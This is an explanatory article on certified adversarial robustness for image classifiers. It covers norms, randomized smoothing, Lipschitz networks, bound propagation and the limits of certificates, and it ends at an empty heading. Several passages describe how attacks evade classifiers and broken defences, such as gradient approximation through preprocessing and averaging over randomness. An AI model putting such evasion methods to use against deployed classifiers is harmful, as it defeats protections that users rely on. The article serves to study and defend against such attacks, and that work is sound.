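# Certified adversarial robustness: what the size of a certified radius says about protection

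## Adversarial examples, distances and the certified radius

Certified adversarial robustness is a branch of machine learning concerned with proving that small changes to an input cannot change a classifier's answer. A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "cat" or "truck" for a photograph, or "spam" or "legitimate" for an email. Most modern image classifiers are neural networks, which compute a score for every class and output the class with the highest score. They do well on ordinary images, but an attacker can usually find a change, often too small for a person to notice, that produces a wrong answer. The change is called a perturbation, the altered input is an adversarial example, and the procedure for finding the change is an attack. A certified radius is a distance around one input within which it has been proved that no perturbation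 changes the answer.

Research on adversarial examples began in computer security, with attacks on linear spam filters, which add up weighted features of a message. According to *Wild Patterns* (2017), a history of the field, the idea then spread that nonlinear models might be harder to evade. Biggio, Corona and colleagues attacked both linear and nonlinear classifiers in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2017, first presented in 2013). Their method follows the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the input moves the classifier's score fastest. Applied to malicious PDF files, it added harmless keywords until the classifier passed the file, and five to ten additions were almost always enough to evade a linear classifier. It also altered a handwritten "3" until the classifier labelled it "7", although the result looked little like a 7.

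Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found the same fragility in deep image networks and coined the term "adversarial example". They searched for the smallest perturbation that would move an image into a chosen wrong class while keeping every pixel in its legal range. For every network and sample they studied, they found a perturbation that was hard to see. Random noise was far less damaging. Networks still correctly classified 51% of handwritten digits under noise that made them barely readable, while adversarial perturbations with about a sixteenth of that spread reduced accuracy to zero. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) points out that linear classifiers have the same problem, so depth is not the cause. The weakness has persisted through several generations of models. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026),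 in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, used techniques about a decade old to mislead current commercial AI systems with slightly altered images.

### Measuring a perturbation

To call a change to an image "small", we need a way to measure its size. A computer stores an image as a list of numbers between 0 and 255, with one number per pixel for a grey image and three for a colour one. Researchers usually divide these numbers by 255, so values run from 0 to 1 and a step of one level is about 0.004. The perturbation, written δ, is the list of differences between the altered image and the original.

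Take a grey image of four pixels, x = (0.50, 0.60, 0.40, 0.30), and suppose an attacker turns it into (0.52, 0.56, 0.44, 0.38). The perturbation is δ = (0.02, −0.04, 0.04, 0.08). Three measures of its size, all members of the family of l_p norms, are in common use:

| Norm | Rule | Size of δ |
|---|---|---|
| l_1 | Add up the changes, ignoring signs | 0.02 + 0.04 + 0.04 + 0.08 = 0.18 |
| l_2 | Square the changes, add them, take the square root | √(0.0004 + 0.0016 + 0.0016 + 0.0064) = √0.01 = 0.10 |
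| l_infinity | Take the largest single change | 0.08 |

The l_2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance. The l_infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel, here about 20 grey levels, however many pixels change. *SoK*, a survey of the field by Li, Xie and Li (2020), describes the set of all perturbations up to a given size for a two-pixel image as a diamond under l_1, a circle under l_2 and a square under l_infinity. A phrase like "robust up to 0.1" is therefore meaningless without a stated norm. The attack budget, written ε (epsilon), is the largest perturbation the attacker is assumed to make, measured in the chosen norm.

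### Why testing against attacks was not enough

For years, researchers judged defences by attacking them and counting the inputs that were still classified correctly, but later attacks repeatedly showed that the defences were much weaker than reported.

Defensive distillation is a typical case. This training method inflates the numbers entering the network's last step as a side effect, and standard attacks on the trained network failed. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) shrank those numbers inside the attack and made two other minor changes. Their attack made the network assign a wrong class of their choice to 96.4% of digit images, while altering 4.7% of the pixels on average. A month later, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) added stronger attacks for three distance measures that also defeated distillation.

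The failure was common. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from a single leading conference, each supposed to withstand an attacker with full access to the model. Seven owed their apparent strength to gradients that were missing, random or numerically useless. Some of these defences first cleaned the image with a step that gradients cannot pass through. The attack ran that step normally in the forward direction but computed the gradient as if the step left the image unchanged, which is nearly true. Against defences that randomised the image, the attack averaged the gradient over many random draws. The attacks broke six of the seven defences completely and the seventh partially, using adversarial examples that earlier attacks had failed to find.

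Researchers responded by asking developers to design attacks specifically against their own defences, but Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, broke thirteen published defences whose developers had tried to do so. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) gives part of the reason: researchers had tuned all existing attacks to earlier defences, so there is a good chance that any one of them will work poorly on a new defence for reasons unrelated to robustness. By 2025, later work had shown more than thirty peer-reviewed defences to be ineffective, according to Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) in *AutoAdvExBench*.

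Adversarial training did hold up in the 2018 study. In this method, the developer generates adversarial examples during training and teaches the model to classify them correctly. One model trained this way kept 47% accuracy on small colour photographs against l_infinity perturbations of 0.031, about 8 grey levels. But that accuracy was measured only against the attacks that Athalye and colleagues ran. A better attack could lower it, and testing cannot establish by how much.

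An attacker needs only one perturbation that works, so a defender has to rule out all of them. Even if an attacker may only raise or lower each pixel of a 28-by-28 digit image by a single grey level, or leave it alone, there are 3^784 possible perturbations, roughly 10^374, which is too many to try one by one. Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, described an "arms race" that attackers were winning by default, since being fooled even once may have serious consequences. They argued for classifiers with a guarantee that holds even if the attacker knows everything about the model, and trained a digit classifier whose error rate provably stays below 5.8% under any attack with an l_infinity budget of 0.1. This bound holds however skilled the attacker is, but it does not cover perturbations that exceed 0.1 in the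 l_infinity norm.

### The true radius and the certified radius

For a classifier F and an input x, the true robust radius r* is the distance from x to the nearest input that gets a different prediction. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, write it as

r* = inf { ‖x − x′‖_p : x′ ∈ S, F(x′) ≠ F(x) }.

Here S is the set of permissible inputs (for images, every list of pixel values between 0 and 1), ‖·‖_p is the chosen norm, and "inf" is the greatest lower bound, which in practice means the minimum. The definition depends only on whether the prediction changes, not on whether it is correct, so an input that the model gets wrong also has a true robust radius.

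Computing r* is usually infeasible. A certified radius R is a proven lower bound on r* for one input and one norm. Any perturbation smaller than R leaves the prediction unchanged. The prediction may change just beyond R, or it may hold for much larger perturbations.

A successful attack gives an upper bound on r*, and a proof gives a lower bound. If an attack on an image succeeds with a perturbation of length 0.9, and a proof covers all perturbations of that image up to length 0.4, then r* is between 0.4 and 0.9. Finding a shorter successful perturbation or proving a larger radius can narrow this range.

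A certification method is sound if it never certifies a radius larger than r*. It is complete if it also settles every case, which for a radius means R = r*. Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, state this as the condition that any radius larger than R includes at least one input with a different prediction. Many methods instead test whether any perturbation within a fixed ε changes the prediction. A sound and complete method always gives the correct answer. A sound but incomplete method either proves that no such perturbation exists or does not certify the input. It may fail to certify an input that is safe, so this failure is only weak evidence that such a perturbation exists. For methods that rely on random sampling, soundness holds only with a stated confidence, such as 99.9%.

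A certified radius applies to a single input, so researchers usually summarise a whole test set by its certified accuracy at radius r, the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and that have a certified radius of at least r. Suppose a model classifies four of five test images correctly, with certified radii of 0.8, 0.5, 0.2 and 0, and misclassifies the fifth, which has a radius of 0.9. Certified accuracy is 80% at radius 0 (the ordinary accuracy), 40% at radius 0.3 and 20% at radius 0.6. The fifth image never counts, however large its radius. The share of inputs that are both correctly classified and truly robust at r is at least the certified accuracy at r, provided the certification method is sound, and at most the accuracy under attack.

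### A case where the radius is exact

For one kind of model the whole calculation fits on a few lines. A linear classifier with two classes multiplies each input value by a weight, adds the products and a constant b, and looks at the sign of the result. Its score is w·x + b, where w is the list of weights. Its true robust radius in the l_2 norm, as Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, note, is exactly

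r* = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖,

where ‖w‖ is the l_2 length of the weights.

Let w = (2, −4, 4, 8) and b = −3.4, and let x = (0.50, 0.60, 0.40, 0.30), the four-pixel image from before. Then w·x = 1.0 − 2.4 + 1.6 + 2.4 = 2.6, and the score is 2.6 − 3.4 = −0.8. A negative score means "dark" and a positive score means "light", so the prediction is "dark". The length of w is √(4 + 16 + 16 + 64) = 10, so the radius is 0.8 / 10 = 0.08.

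Adding δ to the image changes the score by w·δ, which is at most ‖w‖ times ‖δ‖ (the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality). Raising the score from −0.8 to zero therefore takes a perturbation of length at least 0.8 / 10 = 0.08, so the radius is sound. It is also complete, because a perturbation of exactly that length in the direction of w is enough to bring the score to zero. The resulting image is (0.516, 0.568, 0.432, 0.364), and any further step in that direction changes the prediction to "light".

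The earlier perturbation, (0.02, −0.04, 0.04, 0.08), points in that direction. Its length is 0.10, which exceeds the radius, and it raises the score by 1.0, from −0.8 to +0.2, so the prediction changes. A perturbation that raises only the first pixel by 0.10 has the same l_2 length but adds just 0.2 to the score, so the prediction stays the same. The radius reflects the worst direction, and in most other directions changing the prediction takes a considerably larger perturbation.

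The size of the score alone does not determine the radius. Multiplying all the weights and b by ten changes the score to −8, which looks much more decisive, but it also increases the length of w to 100, so the radius is still 0.08. The radius does depend on the norm. For the same classifier and image, the exact radius is 0.10 in l_1 (where the whole change goes into the fourth pixel, which has the largest weight) and about 0.044 in l_infinity (where all four pixels change at once).

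### Robust and certifiable are different things

The linear classifier is as certifiable as a model can be, because its radius takes one division to compute, but it need not be robust. If b is −2.61 instead of −3.4, the score of the same image becomes −0.01 and its radius 0.001, about a quarter of one grey level. The certificate is still exact, but the image has almost no protection. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Lipschitz Thinking* using linear classifiers with small margins, and treat robustness and certifiability as logically independent.

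The reverse case, in which a network is hard to fool but nobody has a workable way to prove it, matters more in practice. Li and colleagues report that complete methods can certify high robustness in small models hardened with strong empirical defences, while most incomplete methods produce proofs too weak to show it. So a small certified radius alone does not show whether the model is fragile or the proof is loose.

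Loose proofs are hard to avoid for neural networks of useful size. The boundary between two classes is no longer one flat surface, so there is no formula like the one above. Complete verification is NP-complete for common networks, which means no known method stays fast in the worst case as the network grows. Li and colleagues show that, unless P = NP, no fast method can even guarantee a radius that is at least some fixed fraction of the exact one. Practical certificates for large networks therefore give an R that may be well below r*.

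## How certified radii are computed and what makes them large

Three families of methods produce most certified radii. Randomized smoothing classifies many noisy copies of the input and takes a majority vote. Lipschitz-bounded networks have a built-in limit on how fast their scores can change. Bound propagation computes the range of values each neuron can reach as the input varies. Smoothing and Lipschitz bounds usually give l_2 radii, while most work on bound propagation uses l_infinity.

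### Randomized smoothing

The method starts from an ordinary classifier f, called the base classifier, which can be a network of any size or design because the method only uses its outputs. To classify an image x, the method adds Gaussian noise with mean zero and standard deviation σ to every pixel value and records which class f returns. It then repeats this with fresh noise each time. The smoothed classifier g predicts the class that f returns most often. The certificate covers only g, and f may be as fragile as any other network.

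Let p_A be the probability that f returns the most common class on a noisy copy, and p_B the probability that it returns the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved that g keeps its prediction under every perturbation with an l_2 length below

R = (σ/2) (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

The function Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve: 0.5 becomes 0, 0.84 becomes about 1, and 0.99 becomes 2.33. The certification procedure sets p_B = 1 − p_A rather than estimating p_B separately. This assumes that every remaining vote goes to a single rival, and it simplifies the formula to R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

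With σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.99, the radius is 0.5 × 2.326, or about 1.16. If p_A is only 0.9, the radius is 0.64, and at 0.6 it is 0.13. The assumption about p_B can understate the radius when the vote is split among several classes. If p_A is 0.6 and the runner-up gets only 0.1, the full formula gives 0.38, three times the simplified figure.

The proof bounds how far the vote for a class can fall when the input is perturbed. Suppose there are two classes, "cat" and "dog", and f classifies 99% of the noisy copies of x as "cat". After a fixed perturbation δ, the cloud of noisy copies has the same shape but is centred on x + δ, so the share classified as "cat" may be lower. Since the 99% is all we know about f, we have to assume the worst classifier that fits it. That classifier predicts "dog" at the points whose likelihood grows by the largest factor when the cloud moves by δ. For two Gaussian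 clouds of equal spread, this factor depends only on how far a point lies in the direction of δ. The worst classifier therefore has a flat boundary at right angles to δ, with "cat" on the side containing x and "dog" on the other.

Along that direction, the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. For 1% of it to land beyond the boundary, the boundary must be σΦ⁻¹(0.99) = 1.163 away from x. Moving the centre a distance ‖δ‖ towards the boundary reduces the "cat" share of the vote to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ), where Φ converts standard deviations back into a probability. A perturbation of length 0.5 leaves "cat" with at least 91% of the vote, and one of length 1.0 leaves it with at least 63%. At length 1.163 the guaranteed share falls to 50%, so the certificate doesn't cover larger perturbations.

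Cohen and colleagues also proved that this bound is tight, meaning that nobody can prove a larger radius from the vote shares alone. For any perturbation longer than R, some base classifier has the same vote shares at x but produces a smoothed classifier whose prediction the perturbation changes. Two earlier proofs for the same procedure, one based on differential privacy and one on information theory, gave smaller radii for the same votes.

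R is tight for the worst possible boundary, but a real network is unlikely to have that boundary, so the true radius of g may be well above R. The two coincide when f is linear. For example, the four-pixel classifier discussed earlier had an exact radius of 0.08. Under noise with σ = 0.05, it gives its usual answer in Φ(0.08/0.05) = 94.5% of draws, so R is 0.05 × Φ⁻¹(0.945), which is also 0.08.

### Sampling and its ceiling

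Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so the certifier has to estimate it. Cohen and colleagues' procedure has four steps:

1. Run f on 100 noisy copies of x and take the most common class as the candidate.
2. Run f on 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count the votes for the candidate.
3. From this count, compute a lower bound on p_A that holds with confidence 1 − α. Their experiments used α = 0.001, which means 99.9% confidence.
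4. If the lower bound exceeds 0.5, return the candidate with the radius σΦ⁻¹(lower bound). Otherwise abstain.

The second batch has to be fresh because the procedure used the first to choose the candidate class, and reusing it would make a class that won partly by luck look stronger than it is. For a given input, the probability that the procedure returns a radius within which g is not robust is at most α.

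Suppose σ is 0.5 and the classifier assigns 99,000 of the 100,000 copies to the candidate class. The lower bound on p_A is then 0.989, and the radius is 1.145, compared with 1.163 if we knew that p_A was 0.99. If we use only 1,000 copies of the same image and the same classifier assigns 990 of them to the candidate class, the share is unchanged, but the lower bound drops to 0.976 and the radius to about 0.99.

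Sampling also puts a hard limit on the radius. Suppose that all n copies vote for the same class. If the true probability were p, the chance of a unanimous vote would be p^n, which falls below α once p is less than α^(1/n). So α^(1/n) is the best lower bound that n votes can support, and the largest possible radius is σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n)). For n = 100,000 and α = 0.001, the lower bound is 0.99993 and the ceiling is 3.81σ. The same formula gives the ceiling for other numbers of samples:

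| Noisy copies (n) | Largest certifiable radius at 99.9% confidence |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1.50σ |
| 1,000 | 2.46σ |
| 10,000 | 3.20σ |
| 100,000 | 3.81σ |
| 1,000,000 | 4.35σ |

The ceiling applies even to a base classifier that returns the same class for every possible input, although its true radius is infinite. This is why curves of certified accuracy for smoothed classifiers decline gradually and then drop straight to zero. Raising the ceiling takes a lot of computation. Certifying one full-size photograph with 100,000 copies took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds, so a million copies would take about 18 minutes and raise the ceiling by only 14%. Greater confidence lowers the ceiling only slightly, from 3.81σ to 3.64σ when α is cut from one in a thousand to one in a million.

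### Choosing the noise level

Doubling σ would double the radius if the vote shares stayed the same, but stronger noise hides more of the image, so f makes more mistakes. Suppose that f recognises a photograph in 99% of noisy copies at σ = 0.25, in 97% at σ = 0.5 and in 70% at σ = 1. The radii are 0.58, 0.94 and 0.52, so σ = 0.5 gives the largest radius for this photograph. A clearer photograph might have its largest radius at σ = 1, and one that depends on fine detail might be misclassified at σ = 0.5.

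Across a test set, a low σ certifies many images at small radii but none at large radii, because of the ceiling. A high σ can certify larger radii, but it certifies fewer images at small radii and lowers ordinary accuracy. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the accuracy of Cohen and colleagues' smoothed classifier fell from 67% at σ = 0.25 to 44% at σ = 1.

Training, denoising and higher resolution can all help a classifier tolerate more noise. A network trained only on clean images cannot be expected to do well on noisy ones, so Cohen and colleagues added noise of the same strength σ to the training images. Later work put a denoiser in front of an ordinary classifier, and diffusion models, the technique behind many image generators, proved very good at removing the noise. Resolution matters even though the number of pixels does not appear in the formula for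 R. A large image stays recognisable under noise that would make a small version unrecognisable, because neighbouring pixels carry much the same information and the noise averages out. The same l_2 radius is therefore easier to certify on a larger image.

Choosing σ separately for each image is an obvious improvement, but the theorem applies only to a classifier with a fixed σ. If σ depends on the input, an attacker might move the image to a point where the system picks a different σ, and the proof does not cover that point. To address this, some earlier methods stored a region around each test image together with its σ, but this made the answer for one image depend on the images that came before it.

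In *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) proved that the certificate holds as long as σ is constant near the input. Their system uses two smoothed models. The first picks σ from a short list, and because this model is smoothed, its choice cannot change within a radius R_σ. The second classifies the image with the chosen σ and certifies a radius R_c. The final radius is the smaller of the two. To keep R_σ from limiting the final radius, the first model uses noise at least as strong as the largest σ on the list.

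Both certificates can fail, so each gets half of the permitted failure probability. Replacing α with α/2 lowers the largest certifiable radius at 100,000 samples only slightly, from 3.81σ to 3.79σ. The main drawback is that each prediction takes about 60% more computation. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, Sun and colleagues report relative gains of 16% to 20% in certified accuracy over earlier input-dependent methods at radii between 0.5 and 1.0. This is good evidence that using a single σ for all images had been limiting radii, though choosing the best σ for each image still involves the same compromise between noise and votes.

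### Lipschitz-bounded networks

The Lipschitz constant L of a network is the most by which it can amplify a change in its input. If L is 3, moving the input by 0.1 moves the list of class scores by at most 0.3, with both distances measured in l_2. Let M be the margin, the gap between the highest score and the second highest. The certified radius, as Brau and colleagues give it for the l_2 norm, is

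R = M / (√2 · L).

The √2 appears because an attacker shrinks the margin most by lowering the top score and raising the runner-up by equal amounts. If the list of scores moves by a distance d, each of the two can change by d/√2, so the margin shrinks by √2·d.

Suppose a network with L = 1 gives an image the scores 2.1 for "cat", 1.4 for "dog" and 0.3 for "truck". The margin is 0.7 and the radius is 0.7/1.414, or about 0.49. If L were 50, the same scores would give a radius of about 0.01. Computing the certificate takes a single run of the network, with no sampling and no failure probability.

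Every network made of standard layers such as convolutions has a Lipschitz constant L, but computing it exactly is not practical for large networks. Multiplying the constants of the layers gives an upper bound that is easy to compute, because a change that passes through two layers grows by at most the product of their constants. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) gives a short proof. For a linear layer, the constant is the largest factor by which its weight matrix stretches any vector. For ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, it is 1.

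The product grows very fast with depth. Twenty layers with a constant of 2 each give a bound of 2^20, or over a million, so even a generous margin of 10 certifies a radius of only about 0.000007. The network is usually much less sensitive than that. The product assumes that the direction each layer stretches most is also the direction the next layer stretches most, and there is no reason why it should be. For example, if one layer doubles one value and halves a second, and the next layer does the reverse, together they leave every input unchanged, so the true constant is 1. The product of their constants is 4, which makes the certified radius a quarter of what the true constant would give.

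Orthogonal matrices avoid this problem. They rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length, so each has a constant of 1 in every direction, and so does a stack of any depth. The product bound then has very little slack. Keeping the matrices orthogonal during training is difficult because an ordinary training step adds a correction to the weights, and the result is generally not orthogonal. Many earlier methods rebuilt an orthogonal matrix from unconstrained parameters in every layer on every pass, which was slow.

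In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) instead convert each correction to a matrix into a small rotation and multiply the current matrix by it. The result is again orthogonal, up to a small approximation error that they remove at the end of each pass through the training data. They also had to replace convolutions, the sliding filters that image networks use to combine neighbouring pixels. They proved that a filter acting on a single channel, with the image wrapping around at its edges, preserves all distances only if it has exactly one nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a filter can only shift the image and possibly flip its sign. Their network therefore shifts some of its channels by one position and uses the orthogonal matrices for the mixing. They trained models of this design with one to two billion parameters, whereas most earlier Lipschitz networks had at most 32 million.

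A small L does not give a large certified radius if the margins are small too, so training has to push the correct score ahead of the others, typically by penalising any margin below √2·L·ε, where ε is the radius the developer wants. Brau and colleagues show that a margin can be misleading when L is unknown. On one CIFAR-10 image, a standard 56-layer network had a margin of 10.2, but it fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A network with L = 1 certified a radius of about 0.24 around an image from the same set, which requires a margin of only 0.34.

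As with noise, a larger radius comes with lower accuracy. Hu and colleagues' two-billion-parameter ImageNet model classified 57% of images correctly when they trained it for a radius of 0.14 and 41% when they trained it for a radius of 1. The choice of architecture is also limited, because attention, the central operation of transformers, has no finite Lipschitz constant in its standard form. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certificates comparable to those of convolutional networks.

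Smoothing is also a Lipschitz method. Applying Φ⁻¹ to a class's vote share gives a value that can change by at most 1/σ per unit of distance, whatever the base classifier is. The gap between the top two transformed shares can therefore shrink by at most 2/σ per unit, and dividing the gap by this rate gives exactly (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)). So in both families a radius is a margin divided by a maximum rate of change. In smoothing, the developer sets this rate through σ without changing the weights, but needs extra computation for sampling.

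### Propagating bounds by hand

Bound propagation starts with the box of inputs allowed by an l_infinity budget ε, in which every input value can lie anywhere within ε of its original value. The certifier computes the ranges of values that the first layer can produce from this box, passes these ranges to the second layer, and continues through the network to the class scores. If the predicted class has the highest score throughout the final ranges, no perturbation within ε can change the prediction.

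A network with two hidden neurons is small enough to work through. It takes two inputs and computes

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), score = h₁ − h₂ − 0.5.

A positive score means "light". At the input (0.5, 0.4), h₁ is 0.9, h₂ is 0.1 and the score is 0.3, so the prediction is "light". Now let ε = 0.1, so that x₁ ranges from 0.4 to 0.6 and x₂ from 0.3 to 0.5. The simplest method, interval bound propagation, keeps one lowest and one highest value for each quantity:

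| Quantity | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₂ | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| x₁ − x₂ | −0.1 | 0.3 |
| h₁ | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| h₂ | 0 | 0.3 |
| Score | 0.7 − 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.1 | 1.1 − 0 − 0.5 = 0.6 |

The lowest computed score is negative, so the method cannot certify the input at this ε. The input is still safe, because the actual score ranges only from 0.1 to 0.5. The bound becomes loose in the last row, where −0.1 combines the lowest h₁ with the highest h₂, even though the first requires x₁ = 0.4 and the second requires x₁ = 0.6, so no single input can produce both. Intervals show how far each neuron can move, but not that both neurons depend on the same inputs. In a deep network, this kind of error builds up from layer to layer.

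Linear bound propagation keeps more of the connection. It describes each neuron by straight-line bounds in terms of the inputs, and works out numbers only at the end. Here x₁ + x₂ is always positive, so h₁ is exactly x₁ + x₂. The quantity x₁ − x₂ can have either sign, so the method needs a line that lies above the bent ReLU curve between −0.1 and 0.3, and the best one is 0.75(x₁ − x₂ + 0.1). Substituting this for h₂ gives

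score ≥ (x₁ + x₂) − 0.75(x₁ − x₂ + 0.1) − 0.5 = 0.25x₁ + 1.75x₂ − 0.575.

The bound's lowest value over the box is 0.25 × 0.4 + 1.75 × 0.3 − 0.575 = 0.05. This is positive, so the method certifies the input. The true minimum is higher, at 0.1, because the method approximates the ReLU curve with a straight line.

A verifier can remove the remaining slack by splitting the problem into two cases. If x₁ − x₂ is negative or zero, h₂ is 0 and the score is x₁ + x₂ − 0.5, which is at least 0.2. If x₁ − x₂ is positive, h₂ is x₁ − x₂ and the score is 2x₂ − 0.5, which is at least 0.1. Every input in the box falls into one of these cases, so the true minimum is the smaller of the two, 0.1. This strategy, called branch and bound, makes the method complete.

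Repeating the three calculations for other values of ε gives a different certified radius for each method. For the same network and input, intervals certify a radius of 0.075, linear bounds certify 0.117, and the case split certifies 0.15. The last figure is exact, because lowering x₂ by 0.15 brings the score to zero. A verifier that only tests a fixed ε can find a radius by bisection, raising ε after each proof and lowering it after each failure.

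### Complete verification in practice

One neuron with an undecided sign needed two cases, so a hundred could need 2^100, or about 10^30. This growth is why complete verification can take so long in the worst case. In practice, verifiers avoid most of the cases by computing linear bounds first and splitting only where the bounds are inconclusive.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2026 edition of an annual competition that tests how well tools verify neural networks. A tool earned 10 points for each correct proof or valid counterexample, got nothing for running out of time, and lost 150 points for a wrong answer. α,β-CROWN won, as it had in 2025. It runs linear bound propagation on graphics processors, tunes the slopes of the bounding lines to tighten the result, and adds branch and bound.

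One long-standing test problem for verifiers is a set of 45 aircraft collision-avoidance networks, each with 300 neurons and five inputs. Some properties of these networks originally took days to check, and other checks never finished. The organisers of the 2025 verification competition allowed just under two minutes for each. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) reports that the regular image benchmarks used networks with roughly 0.5 to 7 million parameters to recognise small photographs. There was also an image network with 138 million parameters, but the perturbations to check started at a single pixel. The two vision transformers had fewer than 80,000 parameters and two or three layers, and had to be certified against changes of a single grey level. Deployed image models are often far larger, and the practical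 options for them are still smoothing or a network designed to have a small Lipschitz constant.

### Levers that enlarge a radius

There are four main ways to report a larger certified radius for the same input. They differ in whether they change the classifier or only the certificate:

| Lever | Changes the classifier? | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| More noise (smoothing only) | Yes | Vote shares fall as noise hides the image |
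| More samples (smoothing only) | No | The ceiling rises by about half a σ for every tenfold increase |
| A tighter proof | No | The true radius r*, and computing time |
| A retrained model | Yes | Accuracy on unaltered inputs |

Using more samples or a tighter proof can raise the certified radius R towards the true radius, but not beyond it, and doesn't change the true radius. Increasing the noise or retraining produces a different classifier, whose true radius may be larger or smaller.

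How much a tighter proof can add depends on how loose the old one was. In the two-neuron network, the last method certified twice the radius of the first with the same weights. For Gaussian smoothing, the 2019 theorem already gives the largest radius that can be proved from vote shares alone, so further gains have to come from some additional fact about the base classifier. For complete verifiers, a tighter proof mostly means more computing time, and the returns diminish quickly. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, cut the time limit on CIFAR-10 from 1,000 seconds per image to 100. For one training method this reduced the total time from 1,585 hours to 227, and the best achievable combinations of ordinary and certified accuracy stayed the same.

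Retraining often has the largest effect. In certified training, the developer computes interval bounds during training and penalises the worst score they allow, which favours weights that give tight bounds. *CTBENCH* (2024) compared this with adversarial training on handwritten digits, using an l_infinity budget of 0.1. The adversarially trained network kept 98.97% accuracy under attack, but the verifier did not certify any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. The network trained with interval bounds kept 98.27% accuracy under attack, and the verifier certified 98.26%. Training with interval bounds made robustness much easier to prove, but by the attack results, the network was no harder to fool than the adversarially trained one.

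Intervals give the loosest bounds but work best for training, which Kaulen and colleagues call perhaps surprising. Current methods soften these bounds. SABR passes only a small box around an adversarial example through the network instead of the full box, and MTL-IBP mixes the interval penalty with the ordinary adversarial one. When Kaulen and colleagues tuned old and new methods with equal care, the newer ones were clearly ahead on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 2 grey levels. At 8 grey levels the differences were modest, and the original interval method still offered some of the best trade-offs. They conclude that progress at larger radii has stalled. Their results are somewhat inflated because they followed the field's habit of tuning on the test images, and every method did worse on CIFAR-10 when they tuned it on separate data.

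## What a certificate guarantees about an input, and what it does not

A certificate with radius R at an input x means that

F(x + δ) = F(x) for every permissible input x + δ with ‖δ‖_p < R.

A certificate applies to one input x, one norm and one model, so it does not extend to a second photograph of the same object, or to the same network after retraining or compression. Inputs close to x also get a smaller guarantee. If the certified radius R is 0.5, an input at a distance of 0.2 from x gets the same prediction and has a true robust radius of at least 0.3, because every point within 0.3 of it lies within 0.5 of x.

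In randomized smoothing, the failure probability α comes from the certifier's random noise samples, not from the attacker's choice of perturbation. If the radius R is valid, no perturbation smaller than R changes the smoothed classifier's prediction, no matter how many the attacker tries.

### A stable prediction can be wrong

The guarantee does not depend on the true class of x. Cullen and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier that ignores its input and returns the same class 75% of the time. Smoothing with σ = 0.5 gives every image a radius of 0.5 × Φ⁻¹(0.75), or about 0.34, and σ = 1 doubles this to 0.67. On a test set with ten equally common classes, the smoothed classifier is right 10% of the time, but all its certificates are valid, even where the true class changes inside the ball.

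The same applies to an ordinary model that misclassifies x. The certificate then guarantees only that the model stays "confidently wrong" nearby, as Brau and colleagues put it. To certify correctness, a system would need some access to the true class when it is used, and no current approach comes close to that.

Researchers can use a test set's labels to check whether predictions are correct, but a deployed system has no labels for its inputs. In the five-image test set described earlier, two images have a radius above 0.6. The model classifies one of them correctly, with a radius of 0.8, and the only image it misclassifies has a radius of 0.9. Certified accuracy at 0.6 is 20%, but if a user accepts every prediction with a radius above 0.6, half of those predictions will be wrong. The developer would also have to report how many of the predictions with a large radius are correct, because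 users can't work that out from certified accuracy.

### A certificate does not reveal tampering

Researchers often describe a certified radius as a lower bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial example. Cullen and colleagues object that this assumes the input is unaltered and correctly classified. If an attacker has already altered the input, the nearest input that the model classifies differently may receive another wrong label or the correct one. They conclude in Theorem 1 that a certificate can belong to a correct or an incorrect prediction, so its existence alone gives no information about whether someone has attacked the input.

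The four-pixel linear classifier from earlier classifies the image (0.50, 0.60, 0.40, 0.30) as "dark", with a score of −0.8 and an exact radius of 0.08. If an attacker moves the image a distance of 0.20 in the worst direction, to (0.54, 0.52, 0.48, 0.46), the score becomes +1.2, the prediction becomes "light", and the radius becomes 0.12. The altered image therefore has a valid certificate with a larger radius than the original's.

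The theorem leaves open whether a small radius might be a useful warning sign. Attacks that look for the smallest successful change stop just past the boundary, where radii are small. Cullen and colleagues accept that inputs could be ranked by risk on this basis, but call this a heuristic without theoretical backing. *Et Tu Certifications* (2023) also points out that adversarial examples can receive certificates, and reports that attackers can use certificates to find smaller perturbations. The warning sign fails if the attacker moves further past the boundary, as in the four-pixel example.

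### What the recipient of an input can conclude

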